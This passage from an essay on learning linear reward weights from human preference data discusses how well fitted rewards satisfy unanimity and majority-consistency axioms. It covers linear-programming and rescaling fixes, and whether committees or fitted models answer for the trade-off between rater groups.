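Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a small adjustment to each response's weighted sum. They use linear programming to find the weights and the smallest total adjustment that satisfy every unanimous preference and most majority preferences. When majorities form a cycle, so that no ranking can satisfy them all, the method drops some of them. A new response has no adjustment, so a second version also penalises pairs that the weights alone would rank wrongly.

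They tested the second version on rankings from group deliberations, in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. For a sample of 500 deliberations, the weights alone reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences. The logistic fit reversed 2.24% and 22.71%, respectively.

The logistic fit thus rarely contradicted everyone in this data, but it often contradicted a majority. The improvement is large, but it was measured on the same rankings used to fit the weights. With 768 weights for about 3,000 pairs, some of the gain may disappear on new statements. The features were the coordinates of a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so nobody could read the weights as values.

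Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fit but change the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, the fitted weights agree with every unanimous preference, even for pairs outside the data. Covering all directions equally does not guarantee this if the lengths differ, and even when both conditions hold, the fit can violate pairwise majority consistency.

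A developer can rescale each difference to the same length before fitting. In the example with the copies, this gives the unanimous pair as much influence as any other pair. The weights change to about 0.05 on detail and 0.97 on warmth, and the copy of c correctly moves above c. However, rescaling magnifies tiny differences between responses, many of which are errors when a judge model supplies the scores. Covering every direction is harder, though edited responses could supply some of the missing ones.

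### Who answers for the trade-off

A defender of fitting can reply that hand-set weights have the same problem. If a committee decides that accuracy counts 1.5 times as much as warmth, it imposes that ratio on everyone, just as the 70:30 pool did, and it probably consulted fewer people. In the pool, the warmth group's preferences at least shifted the weights in its direction, while a committee could ignore that group. Halpern and colleagues point out that written constitutions have the same difficulty, because somebody has to combine the principles and use discretion when they conflict.

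This reply is right that every method imposes a trade-off on people who would have chosen a different one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise argues that every way of learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. A developer who learns the weights from data still chooses that rule, the raters, and the pairs they compare.

The difference is that a committee that announces its ratio has to defend it. In the pooled fit, the same ratio came from a 70% share of raters that may have been an accident of recruitment, and the developer can attribute it to the data. Writing weights down is not enough to make anyone answer for them, since St George's had its penalties in a program for years before the Commission investigated.

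A developer can take the same responsibility for fitted weights if it records who made each choice, or at least which group they belonged to. In the accuracy and warmth example, separate fits would recover both groups' weights, and the developer could publish them along with each group's share of the final score. Shirali and colleagues favour averaging over people, because any other mixture counts some people more than others. But a group that chooses more consistently also gets larger fitted weights, so a plain average would still favour it unless the developer rescaled the weights first. The developer has to decide whether to do that, and whether the shares should match the raters, the users or the wider public. It can explain these decisions, and other people can dispute them.
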